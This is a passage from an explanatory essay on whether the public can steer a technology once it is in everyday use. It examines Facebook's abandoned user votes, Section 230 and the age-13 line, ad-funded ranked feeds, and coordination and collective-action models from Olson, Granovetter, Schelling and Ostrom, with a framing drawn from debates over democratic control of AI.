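# Can societies steer a technology once it is part of everyday life? Coordination, lock-in and the case of social media

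## What does it mean to say that society should decide how a technology is used?

Steering a technology means choosing its design or uses through a shared procedure and making sure the choice is followed. Societies do this routinely in some fields. A company needs a regulator's approval to sell a new medicine, and a driver needs a licence to drive on public roads. In other fields, a few firms make the main design decisions, people adopt the product individually, and public debate starts only once it is part of everyday life. Economists, political scientists and legal scholars study why this happens and why a technology in wide use is much harder to change than a new one. Social media is a much-studied recent case, and artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the debate.

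Those who object to such an outcome often say that "society" should decide instead. A television interview illustrates the difficulty with that phrase. On the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, broadcast on 16 November 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, told Anderson Cooper that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies", and gave this as one reason for wanting regulation. When Cooper asked, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?", referring to the head of the rival firm OpenAI, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, 2026). In 2026, Bolt's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* put the answer in a headline on the conservative site Townhall.

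The companies were deciding because no law required otherwise. Congress had not required commercial developers to test their systems for safety, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, so the firms largely policed themselves. Within days, Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) objected to Amodei's remedy, arguing that rich firms can afford to comply with rules that would keep smaller competitors out of the market. This is a general suspicion about who gains from regulation, and it does not show that any particular rule had this effect. Still, it is a fair reminder that if the government decides, somebody has to write the rule, and the affected firms will want to influence it.

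### Who counts as society

"Society" might mean the people who use a product, everyone it affects, the voters of one country, or all of humanity. These groups can want different things, and when a product has users in most countries, no single electorate includes all of its users.

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a way to make the phrase precise. The kind of process they favour starts with a remit, which is the question to settle, and a constituent population, which is the group on whose behalf it is settled. A representative subset of that population, usually chosen by lot like a jury, then makes the decision. They borrow a definition under which the process is democratic if there is "a kind of equality among the participants" at some essential stage. A call for society to decide how a technology is used therefore becomes a proposal only once it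 names the question and the population.

Deciding how a technology is used can involve more than one decision. Collective decisions can arise at many points in an AI system's development and use, so *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one outcome, to the whole process.

González-Bailón (2026), in *The Hardest Part Is Always People*, doubts the view that the public already decides how a technology is used through what it buys and how it spends its time. People want more privacy but leave their privacy settings alone, and they want to be well informed but will not pay for journalism. She argues that markets cannot resolve such contradictions, so they are often a poor guide to what people want. An untouched setting could also mean that its owner does not care much about privacy, which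 weakens the first example. She also doubts the opposite view, that companies simply manufacture the demand. Nobody asked for ChatGPT, yet people readily found uses for it once it existed, and the wish to communicate is older than any company. Whether adoption amounts to consent is disputed, but at the least a count of users does not show which features they would have voted for.

### Five channels

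A member of the public can respond to a technology in roughly five ways. The simplest is not to use it. This needs nobody's permission and takes effect immediately, but it changes only what that person does. Someone who gives up a smartphone still lives among people who film in the street, and may still come across a restaurant where the only way to see the menu is to scan a code.

Switching to another product has a little more influence, because lost sales may persuade a maker to change. But this works only if a rival product differs in the way the buyer cares about. A shopper who wants a new television that does not collect viewing data depends on some manufacturer having decided to make one.

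Legislation can reach makers and users together and carries penalties. It is also slow, stops at the border, and requires a majority of legislators to care about the subject at the same time. States can act when the national legislature has not. By Rogelberg's count, 38 American states had adopted measures on AI transparency or safety while Congress had no safety-testing law.

Courts can act without the support of a majority. One injured person with a lawyer can start a case, and a judge can award damages or order a company to stop doing something. But courts mostly act after the harm is done, on the facts of a particular dispute, and under existing law.

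Local bodies and groups also make rules for themselves. A school may keep phones out of lessons, an employer may limit late-night messages, and a family may ban screens at dinner. These groups can decide quickly and know their own circumstances, but their rules apply only within the school, company or household.

### Three tests of control

The public controls a technology only if somebody can make decisions about it, those decisions bind the people who make and use it, and they can be revised. An opinion poll gives the public a channel but not control, because nobody makes a decision by answering one. Revision matters because early judgements about a new technology are often wrong, and a rule that nobody can change is a poor one even if it was good at first.

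| Channel | Who can take the decision | Whom it binds | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not using the product | Any individual | That individual | At any time |
| Buying another | Any customer, if a suitable rival exists | Nobody; the maker may respond to lost sales | At the next purchase, at some cost |
| Legislation | A legislature | Makers and users in its territory | By a later law, if a majority forms |
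| The courts | A judge or jury, once somebody sues | The parties, and others through precedent | On appeal, or by new legislation |
| Local and group rules | A school, workplace, town or association | Its members, pupils or residents | By the same body, often quickly |

A person acting alone can bind almost nobody else to a decision about how a technology is used, and binding a manufacturer requires a legislature or a court applying the law.

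Facebook once let its users vote on changes to its policies, and promised to honour the result if more than 30 per cent of active users took part. ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reports that about 0.3 per cent of its 200 million users took part in the first vote, in 2009. A binding result would have taken 60 million. The company's general counsel, Ted Ullyot, said that Facebook would lower the threshold, but it was still 30 per cent in 2012. By then Facebook had more than a billion users, so a binding vote needed over 300 million people. About 350,000 took part in a vote that June.

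Facebook then proposed to stop holding votes. The German broadcaster DW reported that Elliot Schrage, Facebook's head of communications, argued that the system had encouraged a flood of low-quality comments that did not represent users at large. The existing rules required a vote on this proposal. The ballot also covered the use of data from Instagram, the photo-sharing service Facebook had bought, for advertising, according to *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012). *Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012) reports the audited result, in which 589,141 of the 668,872 voters, or 88 per cent, wanted to keep the old policies. Turnout was under one per cent, which made the result advisory, and Facebook adopted the changes the next day.

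Formally, the users could make decisions together, but a binding result needed about 450 times as many voters as turned out. Only the company could change the voting procedure, and it used that power to abolish the procedure.

Facebook had a reason not to treat the result as binding, but the problem was the design of the vote. The 589,141 were less than 0.06 per cent of its users and had chosen themselves, so it is not obvious why they should have bound the other billion. Facebook could have lowered the threshold, as it had said it would, or polled a random sample of users, which can represent a billion people far better than a much larger self-selected group.

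In response to comments made before the vote, Facebook added wording on how it shared information with affiliated companies and on privacy controls. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), which is about American urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes, ranks participation in eight steps, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Informing and consulting people come below the middle, because those in power can listen and then do as they please. Arnstein would have placed Facebook's comment period among these lower steps.

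One of her examples is a public meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, about a proposal that residents had no part in drafting. The official in charge asked 300 of them to vote by show of hands on each component, such as whether they were for or against a health clinic. The vote decided nothing, and an observer thought it was a little like asking who favours motherhood.

Arnstein thought consultation was sometimes worthwhile. In Denver, planners had assumed that poor residents who shopped at overpriced local stores needed consumer education. The residents explained that the storekeepers gave them credit and cashed their cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. That outcome depended entirely on the planners' willingness to listen. González-Bailón praises New Jersey's recent use of a crowdsourcing site to collect workers' hopes and fears about generative AI. Judging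 by her description, it too depends on officials' willingness to listen.

Ovadya and colleagues describe a six-level ladder for AI, similar to Arnstein's, and illustrate it with rules on how far an AI system may go in persuading people. At level 0 the company writes the rules. At level 1 a public process makes recommendations, which the company interprets as it likes. At level 2 the public process writes the actual rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance. At level 3 the company loses its veto. At level 4 the company commits in advance to start a binding process whenever a stated condition arises, and at level 5 the public system also decides when and how such processes run.

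The public's decisions are therefore binding only from level 3 up. Even there, the company chooses which questions to put to the public, and that is a large power, as the New Haven residents discovered. In Anthropic's own experiment, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for an AI model to follow. This was level 1, because the results informed the model's development. Anthropic trained a research model on them and used one of the clauses for a model that it released.

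Ovadya and colleagues do not claim that a higher level is always better. If the participants are badly informed or unrepresentative, or if outsiders can manipulate the process, making the result binding only commits everyone to a bad decision. Ovadya and colleagues also allow for limited commitments, such as a rule that binds for two years. An expiry date is one of the easier ways to keep a decision open to revision.

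### Why the losing voters could not simply leave

Any of the 589,141 people could have closed their account the next day. Four terms from economics help explain why leaving is a weak substitute for a binding vote.

A product has a network effect when it becomes more useful as more people use it. A single telephone is useless, but each new subscriber gives every existing subscriber another person to call. González-Bailón writes that for a single user of a social network, resisting this effect is "like resisting a powerful wave".

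Lock-in occurs when leaving an established technology is so expensive or difficult that people won't or can't do it, even if a better option exists. A photographer with eight lenses that fit only one brand of camera may admire another brand for years without buying it.

In a coordination problem, people would gladly act together, but each will act only if enough others do. Six friends may all dislike the app they use for their group chat and prefer another, but stay because nobody wants to be alone on the new one.

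An externality is a harm or benefit that one person's choice causes for others who had no part in it. The driver of an old diesel van adds to the fumes that pedestrians breathe. A guest who posts photographs of a party on social media publishes the faces of people who may never have opened an account.

The photographer's lock-in concerns only the photographer, and enough money would end it. Lock-in to a social network is different because most of what a user loses by leaving is contact with other people. No amount of money spent on a better app will bring the user's friends along, so leaving becomes easier only if others leave too. Externalities add a further difficulty, because people who have left or never joined still live with some of the network's effects.

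### Social media as a test case

Social media is a useful test partly because it combines all four in one kind of product. Facebook grew from 200 million users to more than a billion in under four years, between its first policy vote and its last, and enough time has passed since then to compare early decisions with their consequences. The public has also tried every channel in the table on social media, so there are results to examine as well as proposals.

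Social media is an imperfect guide to other technologies. Its network effects are unusually strong because the product consists largely of other people, and a technology that people mostly use alone may be easier to leave. What holds for Facebook should apply only to technologies with the same mechanisms.

González-Bailón observes that discoveries happen unpredictably, whereas people design information systems. She thinks we should ask who designed them and with what incentives.

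## Who made the decisions that shaped social media?

Much of how social media works goes back to six decisions. The US Congress made two in the 1990s, when it limited the liability of online services for what their users post and restricted the collection of children's data. Companies made the other four when they chose to fund themselves through advertising, gather friends' activity into a single feed, add a Like button, and let software choose the order of posts. Facebook let its users vote, but only on its legal documents.

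### Two laws from the 1990s

In 1995 a New York court held Prodigy, an early online service, responsible for an anonymous post on one of its message boards that accused a brokerage of fraud. The judge reasoned that Prodigy was a publisher, like a newspaper, because it had rules for its boards and removed offensive posts. Four years earlier a federal court had dismissed a similar claim against CompuServe, which did not review material before it appeared. Together, the two rulings meant that a service ran more legal risk if it moderated its boards than if it left them alone.

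Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote an amendment to remove that risk, and online services and civil-liberties groups supported it. The House passed it 420 to 4, and it became law in 1996 as Section 230. Under this rule, a service in the United States is not legally the publisher of what its users post, and it may remove posts in good faith without losing the protection. The main exceptions are federal criminal law and intellectual property.

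Hardly anyone used a social network then, so Congress could not have consulted users. DataReportal's *5 billion social media users* (2024) says that most people regard SixDegrees as the first social network. It opened in 1997 and never had more than 3.5 million members.

Judges then decided how far the protection reached. A hoaxer had posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing, and had listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran received threats, complained to the company and eventually sued. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected America Online even after his complaints. It could have ruled that a service loses its protection once it knows about a harmful post. Congress chose roughly that rule for copyright in 1998, and the European Union adopted it for illegal content in general in 2000. The drawback of such a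 rule is that companies have reason to delete lawful posts too, because any complaint could lead to a lawsuit.

Section 230 therefore largely closed the courts, one of the public's ways to influence platforms, to people who wanted to sue a platform over a post that had harmed them. They could still sue the post's author if they could identify that person. Congress can allow suits against platforms, and in 2018 it did so for some claims about sex trafficking.

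The usual minimum age of 13 for social media came about more indirectly, through a privacy law. Congress did not intend to set a minimum age for users. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 required commercial websites to obtain a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. A social network can hardly run an account without collecting such information, and checking consent is expensive, so most companies found it simpler to exclude younger children in their terms of use. The same minimum age became usual in other countries too.

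The age cutoff could easily have been different. An early version of the bill also gave some protection to teenagers up to 16, but Congress dropped that part. Civil-liberties groups were among those who objected to it, because they feared that teenagers would lose private access to information their parents might disapprove of.

The law also applies to a service meant for the general public only if the company actually knows that a user is under 13, so companies asked for a date of birth and generally accepted the answer. Misstated ages are common enough that DataReportal's *Digital 2026* lists them among the reasons its user counts for some countries exceed the adult population. A duty to check ages would have caught more children, but companies would have had to collect proof of age from adults as well.

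### Advertising

The internet came to rely on advertising "more by accident than anything else", according to Schneier on Security's *Let’s Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*. When businesses first came online, users had no easy way to pay a few cents to view a page, and they were used to free access and unwilling to subscribe. Advertising was the obvious way to earn money, and social media companies adopted it.

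"Accident" describes the early web better than it describes Facebook, which chose its business model deliberately. In 2008 Zuckerberg hired Sheryl Sandberg, who had built up Google's advertising sales, and she made advertising the core of the business. The company lost money in 2007 and 2008, then earned $229 million in 2009, according to MarTech's *Facebook Files To Go Public, The S-1 Is Live*. Its revenue reached $3.7 billion in 2011.

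That was about five dollars per user that year, so a small subscription might in principle have replaced the advertisements. The messaging service WhatsApp, which Facebook later bought, charged some users about a dollar a year until 2016. But many people would not have paid even that, and others had no way to pay online. Because of the network effect, a fee that kept people away would also have made the service less useful to those who paid. Free access benefited users, especially those with little money.

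Selling advertising gave the company an incentive to keep people on longer and learn more about them, since both increase its revenue. Schneier on Security traces the collection of personal data to this model, and cites a Consumer Reports analysis in which an average of some 2,200 companies had sent Facebook information about each user. The sums have also grown since 2011. Meta (2026), Facebook's parent company, reported revenue of $60.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and 3.60 billion daily users of its apps that June, or about $17 per daily user in three months. The 2011 figure counts monthly users, so the two are not strictly comparable, but a subscription that replaced this income would now have to cost far more.

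### The feed, the Like button and the ranking

Until September 2006, Facebook users had to visit a friend's page to see what the friend was doing. Facebook then introduced News Feed, without asking its users first. The feed collected friends' updates and showed them on each user's home page. Within days, hundreds of thousands of users joined a protest group, many because the feed broadcast things that had been visible but easy to overlook, such as the end of a relationship. Zuckerberg apologised and the company added privacy controls, but it kept the feed.

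People used the site more in the following weeks, and Facebook took this as proof that the protesters had been wrong. This was weak evidence, because the university term was starting and the company opened registration to the general public that same month. Still, users did come to rely on the feed, and other networks copied it. Facebook could have let each person choose whether to broadcast their updates, and it did so for some kinds of update after the protest.

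The Like button followed in February 2009. Engineers at Facebook had worked on the idea since 2007, but Zuckerberg had turned it down several times, partly because he feared that people would click instead of writing comments. He approved it after internal data indicated that comments did not fall. By September 2012 users had clicked it 1.13 trillion times, an average of more than 850 million times a day, according to a fact sheet reproduced in Facebook's *One billion* (2012). The company learned from each click what somebody enjoyed, which helped it choose posts and sell advertisements. Facebook could have built the button without a public count from the start, and in 2021 Instagram, by then part of Facebook, let users hide the counts.

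Facebook's News Feed had always shown a selection of posts, but in October 2009 the company made a software-ranked feed the default and moved the more complete, chronological version to a separate tab. Twitter and Instagram, which had both shown posts in chronological order, introduced ranking in 2016.

There is a good argument for ranking posts. Facebook estimated in 2013 that about 1,500 posts were waiting for the average user at each visit, far more than anyone would read, and a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often. The difficulty is the standard used to rank them, because, as Schneier on Security argues, a network gains by showing people whatever they are most likely to click on and share. The companies could have let users choose the order. Twitter restored a chronological option in 2018 and Instagram in 2022, but each company continued to set the default.

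The table applies the three tests of control to each decision.

| Decision | Who could decide | Whom it binds | Who can revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (1996) | Congress, and judges who interpret it | Anyone who sues a service in the US over a user's post | Congress |
| Age line of 13 (1998) | Congress | Companies; children can get round it with a false birthday | Congress for the age, a federal regulator for the detailed rules |
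| Funding by advertising | Each company | All its users, unless it sells a version without advertisements | The company, at a rising cost in lost revenue |
| News Feed (2006) and Like button (2009) | Facebook | All its users | Facebook |
| Ranked feeds (2009 and 2016) | Each company | All its users, except those who can and do switch | The company |

By these tests, the companies had excellent control over their products. They could decide quickly, apply the decision to everyone and reverse it if it failed. At Facebook, one person held most of this power, since Zuckerberg had about 57 per cent of the shareholder votes when the company filed to go public in 2012. The public had comparable powers only over the two laws, and needed a majority in Congress to use them.

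### From one million users to 5.81 billion

These decisions came early in the industry's growth. Most of the Facebook figures below come from the company's own data, as listed by the Associated Press (2012). The 2007 count is from The Irish Times' *Facebook timeline*, the 2017 count is from the World Economic Forum's *Facebook is about to hit 2 billion users* (2017), and the last is from DataReportal.

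| Date | Facebook's active users | Decisions around that time |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2004 | 1 million | |
| End of 2005 | 5.5 million | Opened to American high schools |
| End of 2006 | 12 million | News Feed; registration opened to everyone |
| December 2007 | 58 million | |
| January 2009 | 150 million | Like button, a month later |
| End of 2009 | 350 million | First user vote; ranked feed as default |
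| End of 2010 | 608 million | |
| End of 2011 | 845 million | |
| October 2012 | 1 billion | Last user vote, two months later |
| Early 2017 | 1.94 billion | |
| End of 2023 | More than 3 billion | |

In the United States, the share of adults who used social media rose from 5 per cent in 2005 to 79 per cent in 2019, according to Our World in Data's *The rise of social media* (2019). The number of users worldwide rose from 1.48 billion in 2012 to 4.62 billion at the start of 2022, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2022* (2022). The newest count, in DataReportal's *Global social media statistics* (2026), is 5.81 billion at the start of October 2026, or close to seven in ten people.

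The figure counts "user identities", which include duplicate and false accounts, so the number of people is uncertain. Analysts add up the advertising audience of the largest platform in each country. This avoids counting people once for each platform they use, but it leaves out those who use only a smaller one. The long series also has a break, because the analysts revised their figures for China but could not correct those from before July 2024.

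The total rose by 151 million, or 2.7 per cent, in the year to October 2026, down from the 294 million that We Are Social (2026) reported for the year to April. Part of the slowdown may not be real, because Meta seems to have removed many accounts from its advertising figures shortly before the October count.

### Facebook's three votes

Facebook gave users a vote after they protested against a change to its terms. In February 2009 it removed a passage under which its licence to a user's material ended when the user deleted it. Some 150,000 people joined a group called "FB Users Against the New TOS", and the company withdrew the change, according to EPIC's *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012). Facebook then drafted new documents, took comments on them for 30 days and asked users to choose between the old terms and the revised ones. Any later proposal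 that drew more than 7,000 comments would also go to a vote, according to Reason (2012), subject to the 30 per cent turnout rule.

Nearly three-quarters of the more than 600,000 people who voted in Facebook's April 2009 poll preferred the new documents, which stated that users own their information. In *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall* (Ortutay, 2009), Julius Harper, a co-founder of the protest group, told the Associated Press that many users had not known about the vote. Some researchers had already called the exercise "democracy theatre", a phrase quoted by ITPro, and suspected that Facebook wanted protection from criticism more than advice. That motive is hard to prove, and the company had withdrawn terms that its users disliked and rewritten them after receiving their comments.

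How Facebook applied the turnout rule is better evidence. In 2009 it said it would ignore the threshold and treat the result as valid, according to an update to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). The majority had backed the company's own proposal, so Facebook gave up nothing by accepting the result. In June 2012, 297,883 of 342,632 voters wanted to keep the existing documents, but Facebook invoked the turnout rule and adopted the changes. It did the same that December, when only 79,731 people supported the proposal that abolished the votes, although this time it had told users about the ballot by email and in their feeds.

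The rule also favoured the company by letting a change go through when turnout was low. In many countries, a referendum with too low a turnout leaves the law as it was. An Italian referendum to repeal a law, for example, fails unless half of the electorate votes. Under the Italian rule, Facebook's proposals would have failed in both 2012 votes, and users would have kept the right to vote. But it would also have become almost impossible to amend the terms once 7,000 people had objected, a tiny number for a network of a billion. The Austrian law student Max Schrems showed how easy that number was to reach when he urged Facebook users to post comments to force a vote.

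Meanwhile, a regulator had obtained a commitment from Facebook that did not depend on how many users voted. In November 2011 the company settled federal charges that it had violated users' privacy, and agreed to get their approval before changing how it handled their data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook IPO* (2012). The settlement gave each user a right to refuse such changes but gave users as a group no say over the product.

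### Did users and legislators decide after all?

Some would say this account gives companies too much credit. Users abandoned platforms they no longer liked. Myspace reached 100 million accounts in about three years and in 2006 briefly overtook Google as the most visited site in the United States. By 2012, according to Our World in Data, Myspace, Friendster and Hi5 had practically no market share. Users also invented features. Chris Messina, a Twitter user, proposed the hashtag in 2007, others adopted it, and the company turned hashtags into links two years later. Even the ranked feed responds to what people click on and share.

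The companies could not simply impose whatever they wanted. Users invented the hashtag, for example, but they could do so because it required only typing. They could not create a chronological feed that way. A click shows that a person preferred one post to the others on the screen at that moment, but the company decides which posts to offer and whether a click, a comment or a minute of viewing counts for most.

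The argument about legislators is stronger. Congress chose light regulation in public and almost unanimously. Section 230 declares a policy of keeping the internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation", an aim many people still defend. Schneier on Security calls leaving social media unregulated the biggest mistake of all, but the procedure was far more democratic than anything Facebook offered its users.

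Congress, though, debated whether services like Prodigy should be liable for what appeared on their message boards. Ad-funded ranked feeds arrived more than a decade later, and the existing rule covered them without a new vote. Legislators are also responsible for the results of leaving a rule unchanged, but voters find it harder to hold them to account when there was no vote.

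## Why do people who want the same change fail to bring it about?

Many people who dislike a product's design would welcome a joint effort to change it, yet most never take part in one. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes two obstacles that people often confuse. In a collective action problem, people who each do what is best for themselves all end up worse off than if they had acted together. A coordination problem is what keeps the six friends on a chat app they all dislike. A collective action problem usually takes enforcement to solve, whereas good information may be enough to solve a coordination problem.

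### Two games

The usual model of a collective action problem is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game, and Albert Tucker added the story of the prisoners to explain it to psychologists. In the story, the police question two suspects separately. Each can shorten their own sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both serve longer if they both confess than if they both keep quiet.

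Party photographs can have the same structure. Suppose Ana and Ben each enjoy posting photos but dislike appearing in the other's photos. The table shows what Ana gets, using the payoffs Skyrms (2007) gives for the game. Higher numbers are better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Ben holds back | Ben posts |
|---|---|---|
| Ana holds back | 3 | 1 |
| Ana posts | 4 | 2 |

If Ben holds back, Ana gets 4 by posting and 3 by holding back. If Ben posts, she gets 2 by posting and 1 by holding back. Ana therefore posts. Ben reasons the same way, so both end up with 2, when both could have had 3 by holding back.

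The model of a coordination problem is the assurance game, or stag hunt. The philosopher Brian Skyrms traces it to Rousseau. In the passage that Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, quotes, hunters can catch a deer only if each stays at his post, but a hunter who sees a hare run past will chase it "without scruple". This is what Ana gets if she and Ben go hunting:

| Stag hunt | Ben stays at his post | Ben leaves |
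|---|---|---|
| Ana stays at her post | 3 | 1 |
| Ana chases the hare | 2 | 2 |

The only change from the prisoner's dilemma is that letting down a partner who cooperates now brings Ana 2 instead of 4. She should now stay if Ben stays and leave if he leaves. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2003) discusses David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat, who are in the same position. Both do best if both row, and a man who rows alone wastes his effort.

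Suppose Ana thinks that Ben will cooperate with probability *q*. In the stag hunt, staying with the hunt is worth 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, on average. The hare is worth 2, so she should stay if she thinks Ben is more likely than not to stay. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is also worth 1 + 2*q*, but posting is worth 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 2*q*, so posting is better by one point however much she trusts him.

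Reassurance can therefore solve the stag hunt. Ben also has no reason to mislead Ana about his plans, because his hare is worth 2 to him whether she stays or goes. An assurance contract, a pledge that binds its signers only if enough others sign, formally provides this reassurance.

Unlike a promise, a penalty changes the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. If Ana always lost more than one point for posting, she would hold back whatever Ben did. If only one post in ten led to a penalty, the penalty would have to exceed ten points. Ana and Ben could both sensibly vote for such a rule while still posting pictures, and without hypocrisy, because each gets 3 points if both hold back and only 2 if both post.

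Cooperation can sometimes survive without a law when the same people meet repeatedly. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, which favoured "tit for tat". A player using this strategy cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. But people can only respond in kind to someone they recognise and expect to meet again, which rules out most strangers online.

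The stag hunt is also harder in a large group. Suppose that the deer escapes if even one hunter leaves, and that Ana thinks each of the others has a 90 per cent chance of staying. With six others, the chance that all of them stay is 53 per cent, and she should stay. With seven, it falls to 48 per cent, and she should go after the hare, although everyone would prefer the deer.

Leaving a social network can be a coordination problem or a collective action problem. A student who would happily leave if her friends did has a coordination problem, and experiments suggest that many student users are in roughly this position. A student who wishes everybody posted less but intends to keep posting himself has a collective action problem. The difference is that someone with a collective action problem would still be tempted to hold out after everyone else had changed.

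### Why a large majority can lose to one company

Users who ask for a law face a collective action problem, even if leaving together would have been only a coordination problem, because a privacy law also protects people who did nothing to support it. The economist Mancur Olson based his 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action* on this problem. Olson (2008) later wrote in *collective action* that members of a group share in the gains whether or not they have contributed, and that one person's contribution is most unlikely to decide the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* divides the reasoning into two cases. If others give too little, my contribution will not make up the difference, and if they give enough, I will benefit without contributing.

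The problem grows with the size of the group. Olson points out that when one member obtains a benefit for a group of ten identical members, each gets a tenth of it, while in a group of a million each gets a millionth.

Suppose a privacy rule would be worth $10 a year to each of 100 million users, or $1 billion in total, and would cost one company $200 million a year. Suppose also that a $10 million campaign for or against the rule changes its chance of passing by ten percentage points, and that smaller sums change it in proportion. The incentives below are based on the first year alone.

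| Who pays | What is at stake | Payment | Expected gain before the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | $200 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| All users together | $1 billion | $10 million, or 10 cents each | $100 million, or $1 each |
| One user acting alone | $10 | 10 cents | A millionth of a cent |

Together, the users have five times as much at stake as the company, and a joint campaign would return ten times what they spent on it. But the company has a good reason to pay for a campaign, and no single user does.

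Olson thought that some groups could escape this logic. Two large firms in an industry can bargain with each other, and each gains enough from lobbying to do some of it alone. Larger groups need what he called selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. Some trade unions made membership a condition of employment, and farm organisations in several countries deducted dues from the rebates that co-operatives and insurers paid to farmers. Olson observed that no major country had most of its consumers in an organisation working mainly for consumers. A privacy group has the same difficulty, since it can offer its members a newsletter, but any legal privacy it wins also covers people who did not join.

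He also expected members with much more at stake than the rest to carry most of the burden. That may be why parents whose children have come to harm are often prominent in campaigns about social media.

This calculation leaves out elections. A legislator might champion a rule that 100 million voters like even if none of them gives money. But the voters have to notice, and studying a representative's record on data protection takes an evening, while one vote is very unlikely to change the result. The calculation also applies only when taking part takes time, effort or money. Joining the 2009 protest group against Facebook's new terms took little more than a click, and the company withdrew the terms. Protest that takes little effort can work against a company that cares about its reputation, though Facebook overrode its users' votes in 2012.

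### Thresholds

The two games and the lobbying calculation treat everyone on the same side as alike. The sociologist Mark Granovetter thought this a severe limitation, because people in a group usually differ in how readily they act. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), he gave each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, but he also applied the idea to strikes, the adoption of new products and walking out of boring lectures.

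Imagine 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in and the riot ends with one rioter. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as a radical mob and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

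If *r*(*t*) is the share of people who have joined by step *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or less, then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)). Participation stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*.

Granovetter then tried bell-shaped distributions of thresholds, all with an average of 25. As he increased the spread, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. Because only the spread had changed, Macy and Evtushenko credit Granovetter with shifting attention from the average level of interest to its distribution. A survey showing that most people dislike a product is therefore weak evidence of whether they will abandon it.

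Luck also matters. Granovetter imagined a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 per cent is equally common and crowds of 100 form at random. In 37 per cent of these crowds nobody starts, and in another 14 per cent one person starts but nobody has the 1 per cent threshold needed to follow. A failed boycott is therefore weak evidence that people did not want the change, since the same population might have succeeded on another day.

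People may also give more weight to what their friends do. Suppose someone will act once half of a crowd of 100 has acted, and 48 have. If 20 of the 100 are friends, 15 of whom have acted, and each friend counts double, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, so the person joins in. A few close friends could easily matter more than a million strangers to someone deciding whether to leave a social network.

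### Tipping and common knowledge

Granovetter adapted his thresholds from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had studied how residents leave a neighbourhood as others of their own colour leave. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling saw similar patterns in applause, bank runs and daylight saving time, and his main finding was that the same group could settle at any of several outcomes, or equilibria.

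Suppose that 100 pupils use an app. Ten will leave it whatever the others do, 60 will leave once at least 40 others have gone, and 30 will never leave. Without any intervention, only the first ten leave. But if a school persuades 30 of the 60 to stay off the app for a month, 40 pupils are gone, the other half of the 60 follow, and 70 are off it. When the month ends, each of the 60 can see that 69 others have left, so none of them has a reason to return. If the school persuaded only 25 of the 60, the total would reach 35, short of the tipping point of 40, and those 25 would return when the month ended.

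So a temporary push can have a lasting effect on a coordination problem, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the old behaviour returns as soon as the penalty ends.

A group can sometimes get past a gap in its thresholds without an outside push. In Granovetter's altered crowd, two people have a threshold of 2. If they joined in together, each would see two others acting, the window-breaker and the other newcomer, and the remaining 97 people would follow one by one. Each must know that the other is willing, and that the other knows the same about them. Otherwise, either may expect the other to hang back.

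Game theorists call a fact common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. One announcement to a full room produces common knowledge more reliably than a hundred private messages with the same content. A protest group that displays its number of members has almost the same effect as an announcement. People who have quietly left a social network are hard to count, and users of a ranked feed may not notice that a friend has stopped posting.

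### Ostrom's reply

In 1965 Olson concluded that self-interested people will not act for their common interest without coercion or some other special device, unless their group is quite small. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, thought the evidence contradicted him. In *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, Ostrom (2000) notes that many people vote, pay their taxes honestly and work for voluntary associations.

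Laboratory experiments show something similar. In a typical set-up, ten people can each put tokens into a common fund. When one of them puts in 10 tokens, everyone, including the giver, receives 5. The group receives 50, but the giver is 5 tokens worse off, so a purely selfish player would give nothing. Ostrom reports that players give 40 to 60 per cent of their tokens at first. Contributions then fall, and over 70 per cent of players give nothing in a round they know is the last.

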